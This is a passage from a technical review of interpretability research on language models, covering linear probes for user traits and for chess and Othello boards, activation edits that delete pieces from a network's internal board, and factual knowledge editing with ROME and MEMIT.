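In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using about 34,500 conversations from users who had reported their own traits. They trained linear probes on two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The best F1 scores were around 70 out of 100 when there were two equally common groups to choose between, and around 40 when all groups were included. The probes usually beat simple baselines, but not by much. They did best on English proficiency, the trait in the study most like skill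 at chess. One model's probe for education failed to beat the baseline on one of the two data sets.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on artificial prompts with explicit clues about the user were almost perfect on similar prompts, but failed to identify what the model inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better in both directions.

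*Artificial Impressions* (2025) has perhaps the nearest equivalent to the skill probe. It trained probes for a model's impression of a user's warmth and competence, and these probes beat a baseline that only counts words. But the messages were written by a language model instructed to convey those traits, and seeming competent in a message differs from performing well on a measured task.

Player skill has a closer counterpart in language models than the board does, because in both chess and chat a linear probe can detect an unstated trait of the writer. But Karvonen's 90.5% comes from real games, so the fair comparison is with real conversations, where probes do far worse. This is partly because a request for a recipe gives little evidence of the user's age, whereas every chess move gives some evidence of the player's strength. Chess-GPT also has to continue the moves of the players whose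 strength it estimates, while a chatbot answers its user and doesn't have to write as that person would.

### Why readable does not mean used

The arithmetic is simplest at the last layer, just before the final matrix W. If a probe has found a direction v there, and one ignores a rescaling step that most transformers apply first, pushing the activation x along v changes the scores of the possible next tokens by

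W(x + αv) − Wx = αWv

If Wv is zero, pushing along v by any amount will not change the output, however accurate the probe is. The same can happen at earlier layers if no later layer responds to v. For example, a probe on the untrained chess networks classifies players with about 70% accuracy, but the networks' random output makes no sensible use of that information.

The checkers study by Joshi and colleagues contains a less extreme case. They also trained a network on random games. It produced very few fully legal sequences, but probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the network trained on human games.

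Even when a variable affects the output, the direction that reads it best may not be the best one for changing it. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message, without the added sentence about age or education. These probes were slightly less accurate than the first set but steered the model's answers better for all four traits. For education, GPT-4 matched the steered answers to the intended kind of user in 100% of cases with the second set and 87% with the first.

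Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how much users' traits affect a model's advice by adding questions to the real conversations, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Where demographic groups differed significantly, recommendations for the most distant groups differed by $342 on average. Between individual conversations, they differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. A probe for a user's gender could therefore score above chance on these conversations while the model's advice depended mainly on something else.

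There is evidence that language models use information about places and dates as well as encode it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) located structures for time and US geography in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used them to change the model's behavior.

Chess-GPT does not always act on everything the board implies, either. Game records mark a check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the position already shows whether the king is under attack. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that without the sign, almost none of the internal features that normally indicate check become active, and the network has nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that ignores the check.

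## Has the internal board been found in general language models that play the game?

CodeLlama was tested on a story about boxes and Chess-GPT on chess, so the difference in their results could come from the tasks or from the models. Having a general language model play chess or Othello keeps the task fixed. Because these games have exact answers, vague language couldn't explain a missing board. The cause could still be the model's size, its training text or the way it splits moves into tokens, but researchers can vary each of those.

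It also matters whether the model has had extra training on games. Ordinary web text contains some game records, so finding a board in a model trained only on such text would show that broad training can produce one. If researchers first fine-tune the model (train it further) on game records, that extra training may have created the board.

### Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model to predict Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They compared versions pretrained on text with versions that were not. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral, they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. With the full set of synthetic games, the error rate was below 0.1% for the next move, and it was about 3% to 6% when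 the models had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining often gave no advantage.

Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned internally by aligning the models' features with each other and measuring the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The scores of 69% to 97% measure this similarity, not the share of squares a probe gets right. Similar features could mean that both models track the discs, but two models trained on the same games might also agree because they learned the same statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

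For this comparison, Yuan and Søgaard used versions of the models that had not been pretrained on text, and trained them on 20,000 games. A network trained only on Othello records is a game transformer, even if it has the architecture of Llama or Mistral. The result extends the Othello findings to more architectures but does not show what a language model learns from ordinary training. They also did not edit activations, so they did not test whether the models' moves depend on the shared features.

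### Chess pieces in ordinary Qwen and Mistral models

The most direct positive evidence comes from *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026), which used chess as a test case to study what happens inside a model when two next tokens are about equally likely. The study used probes for chess pieces in two general language models with no chess fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Each of the 737 linear probes answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the model's own side has a knight on f3. The median probe was right 96.6% of the time in Qwen and 88.7% in Mistral, and the worst was right 82.5% and 76.0% of the time, respectively.

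A particular piece is rarely on a particular square, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be very accurate on ordinary games. Modenbach therefore generated random legal games and selected positions to make "yes" and "no" about equally common, which makes chance accuracy 50%. The selection did not always balance the labels. Mistral's best probe, for the opponent's king on a4, has an accuracy of 98.9% but an F1 score of only 0.875. With balanced labels, accuracy and F1 would be nearly equal. These figures imply that the king was on a4 in fewer than 5% of the positions, so always predicting "no" would have been at least 95% accurate. The middle-ranked probes do not have this problem.

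Karvonen's 99.6% comes from choosing among 13 possible contents for each square in human games, so it isn't directly comparable with the Qwen and Mistral results. A rough calculation suggests that the boards in those two models are less clear. If all 737 Qwen probes had the median error rate of 3.4%, about 25 answers would be wrong for each position. Keeping only the likeliest content for each square would remove many of those errors. Still, the probes on the larger Chess-GPT network made about one error every four boards.

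Modenbach gives no baseline from an untrained network or from the text alone, and the text may reveal a good deal about where the pieces are. A knight reaches a2 through a move such as "Na2", so a program that remembers the last piece named on each square would often be right. The text doesn't mention a bishop that has never moved, and of the eight Qwen probes that Modenbach lists individually, the two least accurate are both for bishops on bishops' starting squares. The worst is "my bishop on f1". This pattern would make sense if the probes partly relied on the move text, but eight probes are too few to establish it, and Mistral's worst probe, for a pawn on a4, doesn't fit.

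Qwen's written answers are another reason for caution. In a game that Modenbach prints, Qwen lists the pieces before choosing a move, and puts white knights on b7 and d6 and white bishops on b2 and e5. Replaying the game shows that one knight had moved from d6 to b7 and one bishop from b2 to e5. Qwen also leaves out White's queen. Its activations may represent the board more accurately than its written list does, or the probes may be detecting something less than a full board.

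Modenbach also calculates how a rotation derived from the model's output would shift these activations, and finds that the shift is related to the probes' directions. Modenbach never runs the model from the shifted activations, so the calculation isn't a board edit and can't show whether the model's moves depend on what the probes read.

### Interventions in models that play

A search on 6 December 2026 found no study that repeated Karvonen's board-state edit or his skill vector in a general language model, for chess or Othello. Davis and colleagues also used a network trained only on chess moves for their recent edits.

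The nearest causal test uses tic-tac-toe. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train two small Qwen2.5 models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to choose moves. For 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves, they replaced the model's activation at the answer position on one board with its activation from the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It did so in 10 pairs without the replacement and in 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board.

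This shows that the late activation determines the move, but not that it represents the board. Only three layers remain after layer 25, so the replacement may have carried over a move the model had already chosen. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, whereas Karvonen's edits worked best near the middle of the network. Nagar and Tan also pushed middle-layer activations along a direction for whose turn it was. This did not change the output, although random pushes of equal size disrupted it. The prompt contained the whole board, so the models never had to work it out from a list of moves.

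Their probes also show that reinforcement learning may add little to what can be read from a model. Before this training, probes could already identify perfectly whose turn it was and whether a board could arise in legal play. Scores for strategic situations, such as having to block a line, hardly changed with training. The trained models responded to impossible boards with ordinary moves, even though their activations distinguished those boards from possible ones.

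Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, intervened in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that he had trained on chess. The model does some of its reasoning in "latent thoughts", activations that it feeds back as input instead of converting into words. Replacing these activations with a single fixed vector, or adding random noise to them, left performance unchanged. Replacing them with zeros reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The fixed vector worked as well as the real thoughts despite containing no information about the position, so the model was probably not using its latent thoughts to store the board, which it could read from the prompt.

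### How well language models play

Much of the interest in an internal board comes from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In 2023, people found that it could play at roughly 1700 to 1800 Elo by continuing the text of a game, without written reasoning. Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* says this prompted his work. He first considered fine-tuning Llama 7B or OpenLlama 3B, but decided against it because of the computing cost. He notes that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800 and guesses that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data. If so, its skill may come less from ordinary web text than it first seemed. OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't probe it.

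Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, call this performance an anomaly among language models. They consider OpenAI's o3 the best reasoning model at chess. It won a 2025 exhibition tournament on the website Kaggle, where even leading models made illegal moves and simple blunders. Newer models may well play better.

Specialized systems built from language models already play chess well. According to *CHSM8* (2026), a general model with only 230 million parameters, fine-tuned on Stockfish's evaluations, reaches about 2000 Elo with a shallow search. Queen, which connects a language model to a chess network, reaches 2697. Systems like Queen are a poor test of whether language models build an internal board, because the chess network supplies one. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes training a language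 model to answer questions using the internal activations of the Leela chess engine. Some questions are about the position up to eight moves later, so the model has to update the board it receives. Probing the model on those questions might show whether it keeps the updated board internally.

Several groups have trained general language models on chess by reinforcement learning, with mixed results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on puzzles. The prompt gave the position and all legal moves. A separate chess network scored each answer by the resulting chance of winning, and using this score as the reward generally worked better than rewarding only the best move. The models stopped improving once they solved 25% to 30% of puzzles, while models rated around 1800 solved 66.5%. Training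 two of them on 1,000 reasoning examples written by o3 didn't raise this limit.

Hwang's group attributes the limit to a lack of chess knowledge. They gave six models a position and one to five legal moves, then asked for the resulting position in FEN, the standard one-line notation for a chessboard. Every model scored 0.0%. The test is harsh if it requires an exact match, because FEN also records castling rights and move counts, so a model could place every piece correctly and still fail.

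More chess training before reinforcement learning seems to help. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 120 million tokens, mostly best moves and best sequences of moves. After reinforcement learning, it beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess tasks. Models trained mainly on single best moves also became strong, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. In Kshirsagar's study, reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but agreement with Stockfish's best move stayed about the same.

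None of these results shows whether a model has an internal board. The models in both the Hwang and Dionisopoulos studies receive the position in the prompt, so they can improve without learning to track it. Even when a model sees only the moves, a high rate of legal play is weak evidence of an internal board, as Balogh and Jelasity showed with networks trained on chess alone. Failure to write out the board is also weak evidence that a model lacks an internal one. In *ChessArena* (2025), most models reconstructed the position poorly when they played from the moves alone, with o3 the exception. But converting an internal board into text is a separate skill. Chess-GPT never learned to do this, yet a probe can easily read its internal board.

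### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment needs an open model that plays mostly legal moves when given only a list of moves. Legality is a poor way to judge an edit in a model like Kshirsagar's, where about two moves in five are illegal even without edits. Qwen2.5-32B is a natural candidate because Modenbach has already recovered some information from it with probes, though its legal-move rate needs checking first. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes chess-trained alternatives, including ChessLLM, built on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, and C1-4B, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. ChessLLM was rated 1530 when allowed ten attempts at each move, so its first choice is probably weaker.

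The model should give its next move immediately. Written reasoning would make the effect of an edit hard to judge, because small chance differences in the wording can change the result. Modenbach collected 4,000 cases in which replacing one token of the answer with the next most likely one changed the final move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* reports that an ordinary tokenizer splits the names of squares inconsistently, so researchers should read activations at the same point in every move, such as just after it ends.

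Researchers would train probes of the same design as Karvonen's and compare the results with those from an untrained copy of the model. A stricter baseline would be a program that stores the last piece named on each square.

Researchers would also test board edits as Karvonen did, by deleting a piece from the model's internal board and checking whether its next moves are legal without that piece. They would compare the score with that of the unedited model and with the score after random changes of the same size to the model's activations. Davis and colleagues found that edits work best at earlier layers than those where probes are most accurate. The search for the best layer to edit should therefore cover all layers, and the final test should use separate games.

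For the skill vector, researchers would apply Karvonen's method to games by strong and weak players, and again measure results against Stockfish. Game records on the web often start with the players' names and ratings. Researchers would have to remove these headers, or the vector might represent the printed rating instead of an estimate of skill.

Running every experiment before and after fine-tuning a language model on chess games would separate the effect of ordinary training from that of chess training. A pilot study could use a small model that Karvonen has already made by fine-tuning GPT-2 on equal parts web text and chess games. It learned to play while still writing plausible text. Karvonen suggested examining its internals but did not report any probing results.

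If the edits worked only after fine-tuning, the chess results would extend to larger networks trained on games, but not to what language models learn from ordinary text. The strongest evidence against generalization would come from an unmodified model that plays legal moves. Probes would read its board much more accurately than both baselines, but editing the board at any layer wouldn't change its moves.

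## What happens when a piece is deleted from a chess model's internal board?

Karvonen, and separately Davis and colleagues, deleted pieces from the internal board of a network trained on chess. In both cases, most of the moves the network then produced were legal on a board without the deleted piece. Nobody has yet repeated this edit in a general language model.

### Deleting the pawn on c2

In Karvonen's worked example, it is White's turn. He runs the network on the game record, takes the most likely character at each step, and gets a pawn move from c2 to c3. He then removes that pawn from a copy of the board.

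The blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* explains why the deleted piece is one that the network is about to move. If the piece were chosen at random, most of the network's likely moves would stay legal, so an edit that did nothing would still score well.

To delete the pawn from the network as well, he takes the "my pawn" column of the c2 probe, p, scales it to length 1 and subtracts it from the activation x with strength α:

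x′ = x − αp / ‖p‖

The best settings were a strength of 2.0 at five alternate layers of the 16-layer network, and 1.5 at four consecutive layers of the 8-layer one. His public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, subtracts the vector at every character of the game record. The record itself doesn't change, so it still describes a game in which the pawn never left c2. He then samples five moves according to the network's probabilities and checks each on both boards.

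The code tests only White's moves, and only the first 30 in each game. It skips kings, because a legal position must have them. With its default settings, the 5,000 test positions come from at most 200 games, so many of them are close relatives. The results are percentages of legal moves:

| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | No | 99.9 | 40.5 |
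| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | No | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8 | 90.4 |

In the larger network, deleting a piece from the internal board cuts the share of moves that would be illegal without that piece from 59.5% to 8.0%.

Similar edits in Othello leave fewer errors. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc, the average number of errors per position fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Their count is also stricter, because it includes legal moves missing from the network's top predictions. This method would wrongly count errors for a chess network trained on human games, which has learned to give bad moves almost no probability even when they are legal.

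### Why a fall in legal moves can be a good sign

The edit reduces the share of the larger network's moves that are legal on the original board from 99.9% to 85.4%. Some of this drop is what a successful edit should produce, rather than damage. For example, a queen's move onto the emptied c2 is legal only on the altered board.

Karvonen doesn't report how many moves were of this kind, but his totals set a minimum. Moves that are legal on both boards count equally towards both totals, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

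(legal only without the piece) − (legal only with it) = 92.0% − 85.4% = 6.6%

At least 6.6% of the edited network's moves must therefore be legal only without the piece. For the unedited network, the figure is at most 0.1%, because 99.9% of its moves are legal on the original board. Of the 14.6% of edited moves that are illegal on the original board, at least 45% are legal on the board without the piece. The rest are illegal on both boards and reflect real damage from the edit.

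These moves are better evidence than the 92%. Subtracting the pawn's direction might only make moves by that pawn less likely, without making c2 available to other pieces. The network would then pick other moves, nearly all of them legal on both boards, and could still score above 90%. But making the pawn's moves less likely would not cause the network to start moving pieces onto or through c2.

### Choosing the strength

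Karvonen used one strength for all 5,000 positions. When he instead tried a range of strengths on each position and kept the best, about 98% of moves were legal.

That is an upper bound, because he chose each strength after seeing which moves were legal. Some of the gain may also be luck. If every sampled move had an independent 92% chance of being legal, running the same edit twice and keeping the better set of five would give about 97.6%, with no improvement in the edit. Luck has a smaller effect in real positions because they differ in difficulty, and it has no effect if the 98% refers to the network's single most likely move, which the code also records.

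He also tried to calculate the right strength in advance. If v is the vector to subtract and t is the score that the probe should give the pawn afterwards, the strength is

s = (x·p − t) / (v·p)

He set t to −10 so that the probe would score the pawn as very unlikely. These edits did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than edits with a single fixed strength. Removing the pawn from the probe's reading evidently doesn't quite remove it from whatever the network uses to choose a move.

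Some of the variation in the best strength is predictable. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested strengths from 0 to 2 on the first 25 moves of 500 games. They measured strength relative to the size of the activation, so their numbers aren't comparable with Karvonen's. For move n, the best strength was close to

H(n) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−n)

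This gives 0.56 for the first move, 0.39 for the second and 0.30 by the fifth. At a well-chosen strength, the network assigned 92% of its probability to moves that were legal without the piece. The range of strengths that worked also narrowed as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token adds proportionally less to the activations, so a smaller push is enough. They also suggest that later activations contain finer detail, which a large push overwrites.

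### Choosing the layer

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network at one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Legal without the piece (%) | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

The best single layer comes within five points of the multi-layer edit, but a layer or two either way makes a large difference.

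The score at the first layer is far below the 41% that the network gets with no edit (a strength of zero), so the strength he used there must have disrupted the network. The low scores in early layers may therefore reflect a poor choice of strength as well as layer. At the last layer, the score is almost the same as with no edit, probably because the move is already determined by then.

An experiment on Othello-GPT suggests why editing several layers is more robust. Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's internal board at one layer, and the next layer flipped it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the correction stopped. Later layers can use the list of moves, which still implies the original board, to undo a change.

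### Damage to the other pieces

After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes no longer found it, but their readings of the other white pawns became less distinct. This can happen whenever the directions for two pieces overlap. If q is the probe's direction for a pawn on d2, subtracting αp from the activation changes the d2 score by

q·(x − αp) − q·x = −α(q·p)

Deleting the c2 pawn leaves the d2 score unchanged only if the directions for the two pawns are at right angles. If they point partly the same way, the deletion also lowers the d2 score.

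In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found a clear case of this in Othello. Flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, because the two directions overlapped. The network then gave too little probability to B4, a legal move on the board Baldwin intended, but this was consistent with the board the probes read after the edit. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap existed in the network itself or the probe had learned that discs on A1 and B2 tend to have the same color.

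The overlaps in Othello follow the layout of the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds each direction from one part for the square and another for the disc. About 60% of the squares with the most similar parts were neighbours on the board. If directions in chess are built similarly, a deletion should most affect pawns on nearby squares. Some of Karvonen's probes are public, so researchers could measure the overlaps in Chess-GPT directly.

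Counting legal moves is a poor way to detect this kind of damage. If the edit also erased the d2 pawn, most of the network's moves would still be legal, and only an occasional illegal move through d2 would reveal the problem. The 92% therefore doesn't show that the edit left the rest of the board unchanged.

Karvonen tried more precise edits, but they didn't help. Adding the direction for an empty c2, as well as subtracting "my pawn", lowered the score. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* also describes an attempt to adjust the activations step by step until the probe classified the square as empty, which did no better than simple subtraction.

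### The same edit in a second network

Davis and colleagues repeated the deletion in a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. They graded the edits by the total probability the network gives to legal next tokens. Without an edit, the network gives 99.7% of its probability to tokens that are legal on the original board, but only 41.0% to tokens that are legal without the piece. With the edit, it gives an average of 88.8% to tokens that are legal without the piece.

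The reported 88% success rate is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked, and the standard deviation across edits was 19 percentage points. The measure is also more lenient than Karvonen's because it covers only one token, while a full move needs at least two, for its starting and ending squares. A starting square counts as legal if the piece on it has any legal move, even if the network would then choose an illegal ending square.

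Their strength of 0.5 may have lowered the score, because they tested positions after the first move, where Davis and Sukthankar's formula gives a recommended strength of less than 0.4.

Davis and colleagues ran a control that Karvonen does not report, adding random vectors of the same length as the probe's vectors. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's, so a vector's direction matters far more than its length.

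Another comparison added activations from six tokens later in the same game. The network then gave 62% of its probability to tokens that were legal in the later position and 55% to tokens that were legal on the current board, so the added activations did not fully shift its predictions to the later position.

Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will represent one concept. About 14 of the 12,288 features were active at a time. The paper reports a 41% success rate for these edits, but the network scores 41.0% with no edit, so the edits had almost no effect. All the methods used the same relative strength, and the autoencoder edits might have worked better at a different one.

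Finally, they asked whether the same edit should work on a position regardless of how the game reached it. They infer that it should, because different routes to the same position produce unusually similar activations, but this test did not involve any edits. The edits provide some indirect support, since the probe's direction for a given piece and square does not depend on the earlier moves, and that direction worked on average across many games. A direct test would make the same deletion after several routes to one position and compare the resulting moves.

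### Does the network use the board that the probes read?

The deletions are strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves. Editing the model's activations along the probe's direction changes its move, but editing them along a random direction doesn't. The new moves also fit the altered board, including some that were impossible on the original one.

Balogh and Jelasity, who concluded that it mostly doesn't, calculated which way the last layer's activations would have to move to improve the probe's reading of the board, and which way to improve the prediction of the next token. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 of their networks.

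They also trained some networks to predict the board as well as the next token. For the one trained on Lichess games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97% to almost 100%. Yet their strongest attack caused an illegal move in about 35% of games, compared with 39% without the extra training. If the network chose its moves from the board in its last layer, making that board almost perfect should have reduced illegal moves more.

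But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect. The network seems to use the board in its middle layers to work out a move, after which a readable copy remains but no longer matters much. Their method would challenge the deletion results only if it showed the same independence in the middle layers.

### Larger edits, longer games and better moves

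Both chess studies systematically tested only the removal of a single piece belonging to the side about to move. Davis and colleagues give one example of a larger edit. After the opening moves 1.e4 d5, their network gave about 76% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. They then removed the black pawns on d5 and e7 and added black pawns on d7 and e5, all at once. This left White's e4 pawn with nothing to capture and no room to advance. The network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and favoured moving the d2 pawn, with 76%.

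Othello researchers have tested larger edits more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once in 1,000 test positions and reported almost no errors. But they tried many combinations of edit strengths on each position, so their result is best read as an upper bound on success, like Karvonen's 98%.

Baldwin expected separate edits to fail with ten or more discs because their side effects would add up, so he replaced the whole board instead. He calculated the activation that the probe would decode as a chosen board, then overwrote the network's activation with it. In about 28,000 tests, the method worked best at layers 4 and 5 of 8, and in one example the network clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Chess would be a harder test because each square has 13 possible contents instead of three.

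It is also unknown whether an edited network can keep playing on the altered board. *chess_llm_interpretability* samples five alternatives for a single move and then removes the edit, and Davis and colleagues examine only the next token. If the edited network moves its queen to c2, the game record then contains an impossible move, and the network has to choose its next move from a contradictory record. If the edit is removed, the network might well put the deleted pawn back, since the record doesn't show it leaving. If the edit stays on, its side effects on other pieces could build up over several moves.

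Legal moves are not necessarily good ones. In an example from Davis and Sukthankar, the network assigned 76% probability to moving a white pawn on e4. After they deleted that pawn, it assigned 39% to moving the pawn on d2 and 30% to moving the knight on g1, both ordinary pieces to move in an opening. Researchers could use Stockfish to rate the edited network's moves, then compare those ratings with the ones it gives the unedited network's moves in real games where that network is a pawn down. This would separate the harm done by the edit from the difficulty of the position.

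## Do edits to facts in language models behave like edits to the board?

Researchers have used knowledge editing for years to change facts in language models. For example, they can make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Like a board edit, this should change more than one output. If the tower is in Rome, a visitor from Paris has to travel to Italy to see it, just as a queen can move to c2 once the pawn there is gone.

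### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and saves every activation. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one saved activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries the fact.

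Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that these MLPs retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

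Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a look-up table. The input is a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. The output Wk represents what the model knows about it. To move the tower, ROME needs the key for "Eiffel Tower", k\*, and a new output, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome". It then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

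C summarizes the keys that the layer receives when the model reads ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For any other key k, the output changes by

W′k − Wk = Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)

Editing a fact about the tower therefore leaves facts about other subjects intact only if their keys overlap little with the tower's. Board edits have the same problem, since deleting the pawn on c2 also weakens the model's representation of the pawn on d2 if the two directions overlap.

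On their project page, Meng and colleagues show that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome applies the new location in other contexts. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the model treats it as being in Rome, and when asked what is nearby, it suggests sights in Rome.

Three scores have become standard for measuring edits to facts. *Success* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. *Paraphrase* is the same measure on reworded prompts. *Neighbourhood* measures how often similar subjects keep their true answer, such as other landmarks in Paris after an edit to one of them. On GPT-2 XL, the editing method ROME scored 100.0% for success, 96.4% for paraphrase and 75.4% for neighbourhood. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 78.1%, so the edits did little damage by this measure. Fine-tuning on the new fact also scored 100%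 for success, but its neighbourhood score fell to 40.4%.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its scores begin to drop after a few dozen edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They used it to insert 10,000 false facts at once into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT scored 98.9% for success, 88.6% for paraphrase and 73.7% for neighbourhood, while ROME scored about 50% on all three.

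### How the two kinds of edit differ

| | Board edit | Factual edit with ROME or MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations | Weights |
| How long it lasts | One run of the network | Permanently |
| What the information is | The state of the current game | A fact learned in training |
| Where the edit comes from | A probe that reads the board | A search for a vector that produces the new answer |
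| What should follow | Legal moves, which a program can list | Implied facts, which nobody can list in full |

The difference between activations and weights matters less than it seems, because ROME and MEMIT both start with an activation edit. MEMIT adds a vector δ to the activation h at the last token of the subject's name:

z = h + δ

MEMIT adds a vector δ to the model's activations and adjusts it step by step until the model gives the new answer. It then calculates the weight changes that make the MLPs produce the same shift without the added vector. MEMIT's high scores are therefore also evidence that adding a vector to a language model's activations can change the facts it gives.

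The source of the vector matters more. Karvonen trained his probes only to read the board, so it was informative that their directions also changed the model's moves. The search for δ optimizes directly for the new answer, so it might find a vector that makes the word "Rome" more likely without changing how the model represents the tower's location. To guard against this, Meng's group put random text before the prompt during the search, and ROME also penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Even so, each new fact needs its own search, whereas one direction for "my pawn on c2" works in many games.

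Knowing where a model recalls a fact doesn't help much in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of causal tracing, a method for locating where a fact is recalled, with the success of ROME edits for 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The correlation at layer 6 might be low partly because almost every edit there succeeds, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results for other models and editing methods.

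Davis and colleagues found that in chess, too, the best layer for reading the board isn't necessarily the best one for editing it. But the choice of layer affects board edits much more than fact edits. The success rate of Karvonen's board edits ranged from 8% to 86% across layers, while ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. ROME may be less sensitive to the choice of layer because it searches for a new vector at whichever layer it edits.

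### What else should change when a fact changes?

The three standard scores barely test whether a model's answers also change to match what a new fact implies. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects. They wrote six tests covering facts that should change after an edit and facts that should stay the same. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

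They also tried a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". The table compares this method with ROME on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three sets of edits (recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects). Most of the examples use the Eiffel Tower.

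| What the test checks | Example | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The tower is in Italy | 31 | 63 |
| Facts that depend on the new answer | The river in the tower's city is the Tiber | 40 | 78 |
| Facts reached through another subject | Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower is in Rome | 39 | 78 |
| Other names for the subject | La Tour Eiffel is in Rome | 97 | 100 |
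| Other correct answers to the same question | The singer Prince still has a sister after gaining a brother | 72 | 100 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | The tower's height is unchanged | 40 | 75 |
| Average | | 53 | 82 |

After ROME edits a fact, a model usually applies the change to the subject's other names too, but it gets most of the other implied facts wrong. Cohen and colleagues found average scores of 39% to 71% across all the models, weight-editing methods and sets of edits they tried.

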